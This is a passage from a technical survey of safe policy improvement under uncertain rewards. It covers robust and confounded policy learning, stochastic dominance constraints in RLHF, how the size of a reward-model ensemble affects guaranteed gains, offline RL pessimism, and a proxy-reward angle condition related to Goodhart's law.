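Petrik and colleagues show that even when transitions are uncertain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same under every hypothesis, so only the new policy's worst case matters. When the reward is uncertain, a developer can always make the baseline's return zero under every candidate by subtracting a constant from each. Comparing the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case then gives the same answer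 as the unanimity requirement.

### One verdict for the whole policy

Many safe-improvement methods find a new policy and then either accept it as a whole or return the baseline. Chow and colleagues give an example in which this can lose an improvement. A task starts, with equal probability, in one of two separate parts, and the available model is accurate for the first and poor for the second. The sensible solution is to use the new policy in the first part and the baseline in the second. But a method that can't combine the two policies may reject the new one everywhere because of doubts about the second part.

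Suppose the new policy gains 2 in the first part under every hypothesis, and between −6 and +4 in the second. Its worst average gain is $(2-6)/2=-2$, so the developer returns to the baseline. A policy that combines the new behavior in the first part with the baseline in the second has a guaranteed gain of $(2+0)/2=1$. A search for the largest guaranteed gain would find this combination, because it is one of the available policies. The developer loses this gain by choosing a policy by some other criterion and only then testing it against the baseline.

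Since the exact search is NP-hard when transitions are uncertain, Petrik and colleagues simplify it by treating the effects of the baseline's actions as known and keeping the uncertainty only for other actions. Another action then has to look better than the baseline's even in its own worst case, so the method usually keeps the baseline's action in states where the model is poor, but can change it where the model is accurate. They justify this simplification partly by noting that the data often come from running the baseline, so its effects are the best known.

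The test used a simulated website with 36 states, one for each combination of 12 stages of a customer's visit and 3 levels of customer condition, such as satisfaction. The rewards depended only on the stage, and the baseline was the policy that would be optimal if the customer's condition didn't matter. The model was built from data collected by choosing actions at random, and the results are averages over 40 runs.

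With few samples, the shortcut produced significantly better policies than the accept-or-reject methods. A policy that trusted the estimated model completely could be much worse than the baseline. The shortcut's success is more impressive because the data came from random actions, so the effects of the baseline's actions were no better known than those of other actions.

A second test involved buying and selling energy with a battery. The physics of the battery was known, but how prices moved between ten levels was not. The baseline came from a simplified version of the problem with three price levels. Low prices appeared more often in the data than high ones, so uncertainty varied from state to state. The shortcut gave the best results in most cases, although these are averages over only five runs. Its theoretical guarantee also depends on the baseline's effects actually being known.

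Falling back to the baseline in some states is different from requiring an improvement in every state. The first makes more policies available, and the second allows fewer. Consider two equally common prompts and two reward models, with one alternative answer to each prompt:

| Change | Gain under R1 | Gain under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to prompt 1 | +3 | −1 |
| New answer to prompt 2 | −1 | +3 |
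| Both, averaged over prompts | +1 | +1 |

If the assistant must do no worse than the baseline on each prompt, it can't make either change, so it keeps the baseline. If only the average over prompts counts, it can make both changes and gain 1 under each reward model. Requiring improvement prompt by prompt has the same effect as allowing a different reward model to be right for each prompt, with R2 right for the first and R1 for the second.

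Sometimes a developer wants that protection. If R2 is right, people who only ask the first prompt lose out and gain nothing from an improvement on the second. In a hospital, the two prompts would be two groups of patients, and many doctors would object to harming one group to help the other. But if the same people ask both prompts, the stricter requirement blocks a change that would benefit them whichever model is right.

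### When an uncertain effect keeps the old decision

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact rule for when a decision about a group of people should stay as it is. The aim is to decide who should get a treatment, such as job training, using records of people who partly chose for themselves whether to get it. Motivated people may be more likely both to take the training and to earn more afterwards, so the records can't fully separate the effect of the training from that of motivation.

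Among people with the same recorded characteristics, such hidden factors can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most a number $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda=1$, hidden factors have no influence, and the records determine the average effect of the treatment. If $\Lambda$ is larger, the records determine only an interval for that effect. The treatment could be worth any value in the interval, which makes this problem closer to uncertainty about rewards than Petrik and colleagues' problem is.

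The rule that maximises the guaranteed gain over a baseline is then simple:

| Interval for the average effect | Decision |
|---|---|
| Zero or above throughout | Treat |
| Zero or below throughout | Don't treat |
| Contains both negative and positive values | Do what the baseline does |

The limit on hidden factors applies to each group separately, so the worst case can occur in every group at once. A sure gain in one group therefore can't justify a doubtful change in another, and the best rule for the whole population is also the best rule for each group. The lower end of the interval is the worst possible outcome with treatment minus the best possible outcome without it. Both extremes can occur under the same hypothesis, so here comparing treatment with no treatment under one hypothesis at a time is no more lenient than comparing the worst outcome of the first with the best outcome of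 the second.

Jin and colleagues applied this method to 9,223 applicants in a large American study of job training. The outcome was earnings over 30 months, minus a cost of $1,216 for each person trained, and the baseline was to train nobody. The policies could use only cut-offs for education and previous earnings. The resulting policy trained almost everyone with $\Lambda=1$ but almost no one with $\Lambda=1.5$, because the bottom of the interval was then below zero for nearly every applicant. A comparison with bounds from the study's random assignment of eligibility suggested a $\Lambda$ of 2.5 for this method, well above the value at which it trained almost no one.

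If the baseline had been to train everyone, the same rule would have kept nearly everyone in training, so this result doesn't show that the training was useless. At $\Lambda=1$ the estimated effects of training were positive for almost all applicants, and a larger $\Lambda$ only widens the intervals around those estimates, so their upper ends stay above zero. The records were too weak to justify departing from either baseline, so the choice of baseline decided the outcome.

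The result also depends on the form of comparison. When Jin and colleagues compared the worst outcome with training to the worst outcome without it, the method at $\Lambda=2$ still assigned training to people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. But this comparison does not guarantee an improvement. If a group's outcome is between 4 and 10 with training and between 3 and 9 without it, the method assigns training because the worst outcome is higher with it, even though training could lower the group's outcome by 5. The method also became very conservative as $\Lambda$ increased, assigning training to only about 4.6% of applicants at $\Lambda=2.5$.

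Another criterion, minimax regret, ignores the baseline and minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best decision. For a group whose effect is between −1 and +3, the resulting policy gives the treatment with probability 3/4. The shortfall is then 0.75 at either extreme, a quarter of 3 if the effect is +3 and three quarters of 1 if it is −1. This avoids collapse, but if the true effect is −1, the group does worse than it would have without treatment.

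Some of the caution in earlier methods came from imprecise calculation. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* also maximises the worst-case gain over a baseline, but according to Jin and colleagues its estimate of that gain is lower than the assumptions require. In their simulations, with 2,000 people in each dataset, the share it treated fell much more steeply as the assumed hidden influence grew. A developer whose method returns to the baseline should therefore check whether the method computes the worst-case gain exactly or only a lower bound on it.

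Jin and colleagues also consider letting people keep choosing for themselves. The records already show the average outcome when they do, so only the alternative is uncertain. The version of the rule that compares worst cases makes training compulsory for a group only if the members who now decline it would benefit even in the worst case. If the records support neither compulsory training nor exclusion, people keep choosing for themselves.

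### Requiring a better distribution

A policy with a higher average return can still have more bad outcomes. A developer who worries about this can require the new policy's whole distribution of returns to be better than the baseline's. First-order stochastic dominance means that for every threshold, the new policy is no more likely than the baseline to fall below it. An equivalent definition uses utility functions, which convert returns into how much they matter. If $X_r(\pi)$ is the random total return of a policy under a candidate reward $r$, dominance under every candidate requires

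$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(X_r(\pi))\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(X_r(\pi_0))\bigr]\qquad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal{R}\text{ and every increasing }u.$$

Functions that are flat in places count as increasing here. Second-order dominance requires the comparison to hold only for increasing functions that are also concave, meaning that extra return adds less utility when the return is already high. The unanimity requirement uses only $u(x)=x$. Under dominance, each candidate reward can block a change through any of these utility functions, rather than through that one alone.

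Suppose there is one candidate reward and the baseline always returns 5. A new policy returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, so its average is 9.4. Take the utility function $u(x)=\min(x,5)$, which ignores anything above 5. The baseline's expected utility is 5, and the new policy's is $0.9\times5+0.1\times4=4.9$. This function is increasing and concave, so the new policy fails both kinds of dominance.

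Using the new policy less often doesn't help. If the developer follows it with probability $p$ and the baseline otherwise, the utility is $5-0.1p$, which is below 5 unless $p$ is zero. Only the baseline itself passes, even though the average return could nearly double. Almost stochastic dominance, a relaxed version of the test, tolerates small violations such as this one.

The result changes if the baseline is also risky. If the baseline returns 3 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise, the new policy dominates it, because the new policy never returns less than 3 and is no more likely than the baseline to return less than 5.

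A developer only has to check the returns that the baseline can actually have. For first-order dominance, the new policy must be no more likely than the baseline to fall below each of these returns. For second-order dominance, it must fall short of each by no more than the baseline does, on average. With four candidate rewards and ten possible baseline returns under each, there are 40 conditions instead of 4. More conditions don't necessarily make the test stricter, though. A baseline that always has the same return gives only one condition per candidate, and that condition forbids any chance of doing worse.

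When an assistant answers a single prompt, applying a utility function to a reward gives another reward function. Dominance is therefore the unanimity requirement applied to a larger set of candidate rewards. The argument about blocking mixtures still applies, with each weight now on a pair of a utility function and a reward. For each reward, the weighted sum of its utility functions is also a utility function, so proving that no policy can beat the baseline by a margin in every condition amounts to finding one suitable utility function for each reward.

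The example with long and short answers shows how much stricter this is. Under R1 and R2, randomising between the long answer L and the short answer S gave an average gain of 7/8 over the medium answer M. Now use a utility function that counts losses relative to M and ignores gains:

| Answer | R1, losses only | R2, losses only | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
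| S | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

M is the single best answer under the equal mixture, so no other policy dominates it under both rewards. In general, if the baseline always gives the same answer to a prompt, a policy can dominate it only by giving answers that score at least as high under every candidate reward. Randomising between answers that score well under different candidates made improvement possible when only averages counted, but it doesn't help here.

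For longer tasks, the utility applies to the total return and is not a sum of separate utilities for each step. A developer can handle this by adding the reward collected so far to the state, though this makes the problem much larger. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies still gives the average of their two return distributions, so the argument about blocking mixtures still holds, with distributions in place of average returns.

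Adding every weighted average of the candidate rewards to the candidate set doesn't change which policies meet the requirement on averages, but it can change which policies meet the dominance requirement. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the baseline returns 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second, or the reverse. A new policy returns either 1 under both or 11 under both, with equal probability. The new policy dominates under each reward alone, because it returns 1 or 11 where the baseline returns 0 or 10. But under the average of the two rewards, the baseline always returns 5, while the new policy returns 1 half the time, so it no longer dominates.

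The baseline always earns one of the two rewards, while the new policy sometimes earns neither. Whether this should count against the new policy depends on what the rewards represent. If they are two goals that both matter, it's reasonable to count it. If they are two guesses and one of them is right, their average need not matter.

### Dominance in language-model training

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies first-order dominance to the harmfulness of a language model's answers. It builds on Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The average can stay below the limit even if a few answers are very harmful, so the paper compares the whole distribution of harm scores with the baseline's.

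They do this with quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the cost that 90% of answers don't exceed. If $Q_\pi(q)$ is the new policy's cost at quantile $q$, the training constraint is

$$\int_0^1\max\bigl(Q_{\pi_0}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\bigr)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The constraint adds up the improvements and ignores every quantile at which the new policy is more harmful, so it doesn't enforce dominance. Suppose the cost falls by 20 for nine tenths of the quantiles and rises by 300 for the most harmful tenth. The left-hand side is 18, well above the $\kappa$ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, but the average cost has risen by 12. They acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk depends on the ignored part shrinking to zero, and say it typically gets close as training converges.

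The baseline can't satisfy this constraint either, because its improvement over itself is zero. If no policy could reach 10, the problem would be infeasible, and the baseline would not be its solution.

Chittepu and colleagues also combine costs from all prompts into one distribution. This can hide worse results on some prompts, and it makes the outcome depend on constants that cancel when a gain over the baseline is calculated. Suppose the baseline scores 0 on each of two equally common prompts, where higher is better, and a new policy scores 2 on the first and −1 on the second. The new policy doesn't dominate. Adding 1 to every score for the second prompt changes the baseline's scores to 0 and 1 and the new policy's to 2 and 0. The new policy now dominates in the combined distribution, although it is unchanged and still worse than the baseline on the second prompt. Comparisons between answers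 to the same prompt can't determine such constants.

Their experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and one cost model for harm. They trained seven versions with different quantile weights, running each three times. The cost model rated 55% of the baseline's answers as safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. In the table, a win means GPT-4o-mini judged the new version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's.

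| Weight on quantiles | Safe answers | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| One quantile | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Upper tail only | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% / 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% |

The last four versions give more weight to higher costs, using different formulas. Five of the seven versions produced a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, and five won more often than they lost on HarmBench. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the version that used one quantile, the share of safe answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The cost model that rated the answers was also used in training, so HarmBench is the more independent test.

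The version based only on the upper tail of the cost distribution had the highest share of safe answers, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. Its worst costs fell, while some of the lower ones rose. It was also one of three versions that scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, as measured by the reward model. The other four scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

All seven versions improved greatly on the baseline, but this is a favourable case for dominance. The change had to be an improvement under only one cost model, and nearly half of the baseline's answers were unsafe, so there was plenty of harm to remove. A baseline that already refuses most harmful requests would leave much less room for improvement, and with several cost models, a policy would have to meet the dominance requirement on each model's distribution.

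## How the number and spread of candidates matter

Even with the mildest comparison, a developer who compares policies under too many candidate rewards can end up with the baseline. The number of candidates matters less than how much they disagree. If two reward models are exactly opposed, no policy can improve on the baseline under both, whereas a thousand models that nearly agree can leave plenty of room for improvement.

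### What one more candidate can do

Adding a candidate reward doesn't change a policy's gains under the existing candidates, but its worst gain is now the minimum over one more candidate. Each policy's worst gain therefore stays the same or falls, and so does the guaranteed gain. In the example with long and short answers, adding R3 to R1 and R2 lowered the guaranteed gain from 7/8 to 1/9, and adding R4 lowered it to zero.

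Adding a candidate that is a weighted average of existing candidates does not change the guaranteed gain. R3 is a weighted average of R2 and R4, since its gains of −3 for L and +1 for S are one third of R2's plus two thirds of R4's. Adding R3 would therefore have had no effect if the developer had started with R1, R2 and R4, but adding it to R1 and R2 alone removed most of the guaranteed gain.

Adding a candidate close to such an average can lower the guaranteed gain only slightly. Suppose every policy's gain under the new candidate is within $\delta$ of its gain under a single mixture of the old ones. The policy that was best before gains at least the old guaranteed amount under that mixture, so its gain under the new candidate is at least that amount minus $\delta$. For example, a fifth reward model with gains of −3.1 for L and +0.95 for S would be within 0.1 of R3. Adding it to R1, R2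 and R3 lowers the guaranteed gain from 0.111 to 0.077.

### If the candidates disagreed at random

A result from geometry shows how quickly improvement would disappear if the candidates had nothing in common. Suppose the baseline gives every action a positive probability, so the developer can raise or lower each action's probability. Let $d$ be the number of independent ways to change the policy. For one prompt with six possible answers, $d$ is 5, because the six probabilities must sum to one.

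Each candidate reward then corresponds to an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, pointing in the direction of change that raises its return fastest. A change is an improvement under a candidate if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with that candidate's arrow. So some change improves on the baseline under every candidate exactly when all the arrows fit strictly within one half of the space. Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, gives the probability of this for $n$ random arrows:

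$$P(n,d)=2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The formula assumes that each arrow is equally likely to point either way along its line, independently of the others, and that any $d$ arrows span $d$ dimensions.

The proof counts regions. If the line along which each arrow lies is fixed and a coin toss decides the arrow's direction, there are $2^n$ equally likely combinations of directions. In two dimensions, the $n$ lines at right angles to the arrows cut the plane into $2n$ sectors. The changes in each sector are improvements under every candidate for exactly one combination, and this combination is different for each sector, so $2n$ of the $2^n$ combinations allow a common improvement. With four candidates, that is 8 out of 16. In $d$ dimensions, the number of regions is twice the sum in the formula.

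The formula also gives the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a common improvement is therefore exactly 50% when there are twice as many candidates as dimensions. If the developer adds random candidates one at a time, ruling out every improvement takes $2d+1$ candidates on average.

If the baseline always gives the same answer, the developer can only add probability to the other $d$ answers. Suppose each of these is as likely to score above the baseline's answer as below it, independently of the others. The same counting argument then works, with each of the $d$ restrictions acting like one more random candidate. For six answers, the chances that some policy improves under every candidate are:

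| Candidates | Baseline uses all six answers | Baseline always gives one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 15 | 9% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.08% |

In higher dimensions, adding candidates makes the shift from feasible to infeasible more abrupt. With 100 dimensions and a baseline that uses every answer, some policy would almost certainly improve on the baseline under all of 150 random candidates. With 250 candidates, such a policy would exist less than 0.1% of the time.

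A language model has so many possible answers that a handful of random reward models would almost never block every change. But the number of dimensions that matter, $d$, may be much smaller than the number of answers. If every candidate is a weighted sum of a few features, such as length and politeness, $d$ is at most the number of features.

Adding candidates also shrinks the possible improvement long before it rules improvement out. In a space with far more dimensions than candidates, random arrows are nearly at right angles. If the $n$ arrows are equally long, the best small step then improves the return under each candidate by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a step of the same size chosen for that candidate alone, which is about 22% for 20 candidates.

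### Why real ensembles behave differently

Reward models in a real ensemble are more alike than randomly chosen directions would be, because developers train them on the same kind of judgements and often on the same data. Even the public reward models that disagreed most in the earlier comparison ranked more pairs of answers the same way than chance would predict.

This shared part changes how the number of candidates matters. Suppose all the arrows are equally long and every pair has a correlation of at least $\rho>0$, where the correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. The best small step then improves every return by at least $\sqrt{\rho}$ of what a step for one candidate alone would achieve, however many candidates there are. With a correlation of exactly 0.5 between every pair, the comparison with unrelated candidates looks like this:

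| Candidates | Unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 20 | 22% | 72% |
| 100 | 10% | 71% |

When candidates are correlated, the first few cause most of the loss and the next eighty add almost nothing to it. Wendel's formula would therefore greatly overstate the loss for an ensemble like this.

A high average correlation isn't enough to guarantee a common improvement, because the bound depends on the least correlated pair. If nineteen reward models agree and the twentieth is the exact opposite of one of them, no policy can improve under all twenty. Similarly, if five models reward long answers and five penalise them to exactly the same degree, the ten models are equivalent to two opposed ones, and no policy can improve under all of them. Ten random reward directions in five dimensions would have a 50% chance of allowing a common improvement.

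### Sets with no information about direction

Some candidate sets contain the negative of every reward in them, so the best a policy can do is match the baseline's return under every candidate. If the set contains every reward vector of length at most one, the worst gain is

$$\min_{\|r\|\le 1}\ \sum_{s,a}\bigl(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{\pi_0}(s,a)\bigr)\,r(s,a)\;=\;-\,\bigl\|d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_0}\bigr\|.$$

Maximising the guaranteed gain now means minimising the distance to the baseline's occupancy measure, which amounts to imitating the baseline. Zahavy and colleagues list both this distance and the worst-case reward among the objectives used in apprenticeship learning.

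Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) describe the same effect in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They start by requiring the learner to do no worse than an expert under every cost function in some class, where a cost is a negative reward. They report an earlier result that if no cost function is favoured over another, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, which gives one condition for each state-action pair. Many of these conditions rule out an action only because it never appeared in a limited set of demonstrations, so the learner must also reproduce chance gaps in the sample.

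Knowing whether each feature is good or bad is enough to escape this, as Syed and Schapire showed in a simulator where a car drove through random traffic on a three-lane highway. Their algorithm had three features, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and going fast. Its input specified that more of each was better, but not how much each mattered. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which matches the expert's features. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

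| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Known signs | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Known signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |

No gain over the fast expert could be guaranteed, because the expert was already going at top speed. The algorithm still cut collisions by more than half without slowing down, which is an improvement under one candidate and no loss under the others. Its guarantee did not require this improvement, since copying the expert would also have satisfied it.

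The developer may also be unsure whether just one feature is good or bad. If that feature were speed, the set would contain both speed and its negative, and the car would have to match the expert's average speed. It could still improve on the expert by avoiding collisions, but the guaranteed gain would be zero. An algorithm that maximises only the worst case might therefore copy the expert, and the developer would need the test with all-positive weights to find the improvement.

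Adding features requires few extra demonstrations. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the number of demonstrations that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features. At 95% confidence, going from 10 features to 20 raises the number of demonstrations by about 12%. The main drawback of a new feature is that it lowers the guaranteed gain.

### A dial between imitation and improvement

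A developer who has some information about rewards, but not full knowledge of them, can often set the size of the candidate set with a single number. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies a method of this kind. The method learns from a fixed set of records produced by the baseline and can't try new actions. The records include the rewards, so the uncertainty is about the long-run value of actions that the baseline rarely took. Instead of candidate rewards, the method uses candidate value functions, which estimate the total future reward after each action in each state.

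The method trains two neural networks against each other. The actor is the new policy $\pi$. The critic is a value function $f$, and training moves it towards the minimum of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\bigr]+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f).$$

The first term is the actor's estimated advantage over the baseline, where $a$ is the recorded action and $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actor's own choice in the same state. The second term, $\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)$, measures how badly the critic fits the recorded rewards and transitions. Training moves the actor in the opposite direction, to maximize its estimated advantage. A large $\beta$ effectively shrinks the candidate set to value functions that fit the records well, while a small $\beta$ admits more that fit poorly.

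Cheng and his co-authors prove that with unlimited data, the resulting policy is no worse than the baseline for every $\beta\ge 0$. The actor's true value function fits the records perfectly, so the critic can always choose it without a penalty. The critic's estimate of the actor's advantage is therefore never higher than the true one (apart from a constant factor). If the actor copies the baseline, the estimate is zero under every value function. The best actor's estimate is therefore at least zero, so its true gain can't be negative. The proof requires the class of critics to contain the true value functions and the class of actors to contain the baseline.

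At $\beta=0$, the critic does not have to fit the recorded rewards. If it can represent a wide enough range of functions, any departure from the baseline scores worse under at least one of them, and the method collapses to imitating the baseline. The developer can reverse this collapse by increasing $\beta$.

With limited data, setting $\beta$ too high is also risky because the critic fits the noise in the records. For $N$ records, the proven limit on how far the policy can fall below the baseline includes a term proportional to $\beta/N$, so the guarantee holds as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than $N$. Cheng and colleagues meet this condition by setting $\beta$ proportional to $N^{2/3}$, a rate chosen to compete with the best policy that the records cover.

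The researchers tested the method on simulated robots. In one test with a one-legged hopping robot, the policy beat the baseline at settings from 0.01 to 10, a thousandfold range. A version that maximised the policy's own worst-case return, instead of its advantage over the baseline, beat the baseline only in a narrow band of settings. For these comparisons, the researchers tried nine saved versions from each training run in the simulator and used the best one.

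The results were less reliable without that selection, when Cheng and colleagues pooled all the settings, runs and stages of training from the hundredth pass onwards. The median policy beat the baseline on 11 of the 16 datasets that seemed to meet the method's assumptions. On one, in which a robot hand used a hammer, it earned 60% less than the baseline. The pool includes half-trained policies and policies trained with badly chosen settings, but a developer who relied on the theorem alone could have deployed some of them.

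The method failed even with a well-chosen $\beta$ on eight other datasets, which came from human operators or from policies that imitated them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent the humans' behaviour, so the baseline was not among the available policies, a problem that changing the size of the candidate set would not fix.

They advise starting at $\beta=0$ and raising it until performance drops. In terms of candidate rewards, this means starting with a set so wide that only the baseline passes and then narrowing it. This works because the developer can measure performance along the way. A developer who doesn't know which reward is right cannot measure this and needs other grounds for ruling candidates out.

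### Which candidates to investigate

The developer can use a blocking mixture to decide which candidates to try ruling out first. Ruling out a single candidate can restore a guaranteed gain only if that candidate has weight in every blocking mixture. At most $d+1$ candidates meet this condition, however long the list is, because some blocking mixture gives weight to no more than $d+1$ candidates. The developer can recompute the guaranteed gain after removing each of these candidates in turn to see how much ruling it out would help.

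In the example with four reward models, R1 and R4 are the ones to investigate:

| Ruled out | New policy | Guaranteed gain | Gain if the ruled-out reward was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 or R3 | M | 0 | 0 |
| R4 | L 2/9, S 7/9 | 1/9 | −0.5 |
| R1 | S | 0.5 | −1 |
| R3 and R4 | L 3/8, S 5/8 | 7/8 | −0.5 (R3), −1.19 (R4) |

Ruling out R1 is worth 4.5 times as much as ruling out R4. If both investigations cost the same, the developer should start with R4 only if it is more than 4.5 times as likely to turn out wrong. The last row shows why values for single candidates can mislead. Ruling out R3 is worth nothing while R4 remains, but raises the guaranteed gain from 1/9 to 7/8 once R4 has been ruled out. Near-copies cause the same problem, because if the ensemble contained two versions of R4, ruling out only one would achieve nothing.

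The developer should then look for a pair of answers that the weighted candidates rank differently. The short answer S is worse than M under R1 but better under the other three. If the developer asks people which of the two they prefer, and their answer is reliable, that single comparison ends the collapse. If they prefer S, R1 is wrong and switching to S gains at least 0.5. If they prefer M, only R1 is left and switching to L gains 4.

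No comparison between two answers could rule out R4 alone, because R2, R3 and R4 all rank S first, M second and L last. They differ only in how much better or worse the answers are. The developer would have to ask whether people prefer M to a 2/9 chance of L and a 7/9 chance of S. They prefer M only if R4 is right. People may find this question hard to answer consistently.

Demonstrations can also rule out candidates. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) keeps every reward under which an expert's return is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Lowering $\epsilon$ shrinks this set. But if the expert's policy is the baseline, the rewards under which the baseline is optimal stay in the set at every tolerance, so no choice of $\epsilon$ can guarantee a gain over the baseline.

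A second expert can help the developer rule out candidate rewards. Huang and colleagues combine experts who worked in different environments but had the same goals. A reward that makes the baseline look optimal in one environment may make the second expert look incompetent in a different one, in which case the developer can discard it. The developer still has to exclude the all-zero reward separately.

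Huang and colleagues' method compares policies by their worst-case returns and doesn't require an improvement on the expert under every reward. It can therefore avoid the collapse, but the policy it chooses may do worse than the expert under some rewards. In their example, it prefers a route that returns 90 under both rewards to the expert's route, which returns 100 under one and 70 under the other.

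### When the set is too small

Each candidate that a developer rules out makes the guaranteed gain larger or leaves it unchanged, but the developer may rule out the true one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert no longer holds once the true cost function is outside the assumed class.

Dropping candidates can leave the true reward outside the set of mixtures of those that remain. If it is still within $\delta$ of some mixture, the policy's true gain is at least the guaranteed gain minus $\delta$. Dropping one of two near-copies is therefore safe, though it achieves little. The candidates whose removal allows a large guaranteed gain are also the ones whose removal can do the most damage if one of them is the true reward.

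A developer willing to use probabilities can compare dropping R1 with dropping R4. If R1 has a probability $q$ of being right despite the evidence against it, switching to S gains at least 0.5 with probability $1-q$ and loses 1 with probability $q$. The average gain is sure to be positive if $q$ is below 1/3. For R4, the corresponding limit is 2/11, or about 18%. So R1 is safer to drop at the same level of doubt, although wrongly dropping it loses twice as much. But a developer who relies on this calculation accepts a chance of harm in return for a better average, which the unanimity requirement was meant to prevent.

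The members of an ensemble may share a mistake, so low disagreement among them is not evidence that the ensemble is large enough. Adding a differently trained model lowers the guaranteed gain but makes the guarantee more likely to be true.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show that overestimating a policy's value can do more harm than underestimating it. They consider an algorithm that estimates the value of each policy from limited records and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Overestimating a single bad policy can ruin the result, because the algorithm may pick it. Underestimating a good policy does little harm as long as another policy nearly as good has a fair estimate. A candidate set that is too small risks overestimation, and one that is too large causes underestimation. This asymmetry is a reason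 to err towards a larger set, but not one so large that every good policy is rejected.

Their method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 0, the method uses the estimates from the records without adjustment. As $\alpha$ rises, their proven limit on the policy's shortfall depends less on the most uncertain policy and more on how uncertain the good ones are. They say the best value is generally between the extremes.

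The penalty should also depend on how much data there is. Buckman and colleagues compare it with a common alternative that penalises any departure from the recorded behaviour, regardless of the number of records. This alternative becomes pure imitation once $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, that happens at $\alpha=0.01$. Even with unlimited data, it is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because its penalty doesn't shrink as records accumulate.

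## Candidate sets built around one proxy reward

A developer with only one reward model, called the proxy, may still have some idea of how wrong it could be. The candidate set can then contain every reward within a chosen distance of the proxy. If that distance is too large, no policy improves on the baseline under every candidate reward, and it's possible to calculate exactly when that happens.

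### Angles and a rule for stopping

Karwowski and colleagues treat rewards as vectors and measure the angle between them, after removing any part of a reward that contributes the same return to every policy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a small step directly along the proxy vector raises both returns.

The true return can start to fall once training has reduced an action's frequency to zero. Training can't lower that frequency further, so it continues in the best remaining direction for the proxy. This direction differs from the proxy reward's own and may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's. If it is, the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.

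They also prove exactly when a change from one policy to another is safe. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $\|\tilde R\|$ for the length of its arrow. A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ lowers the return under no reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy if and only if

$$\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi')-J_{\tilde R}(\pi)}{\|d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\|}\ \ge\ \sin\theta\,\|\tilde R\|.$$

The left-hand side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in the occupancy measure. It can't exceed $\|\tilde R\|$, the rate for a change in the direction of $\tilde R$. To be safe, a change must achieve at least half of that maximum when $\theta=30°$, and at least 87% of it when $\theta=60°$. This is because the worst candidate is tilted away from the change by the full angle $\theta$. A change at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy is therefore at an angle $\varphi+\theta$ to the worst candidate, and it is safe as long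 as $\varphi+\theta$ is no more than 90 degrees.

If $\pi$ is the baseline, the formula gives the condition for a policy to improve on it under every candidate, and checking a policy takes one division. No policy meets the condition if none gains proxy return faster than the required rate. For angles below 90 degrees, this can happen only if the baseline never takes some actions or all policies have the same proxy return. Otherwise, a small step in the proxy's direction improves return under every candidate. When no policy meets the condition, there is a single candidate under which no policy improves on the baseline, because any mixture of rewards within $\theta$ of the proxy is also within $\theta$ of it.

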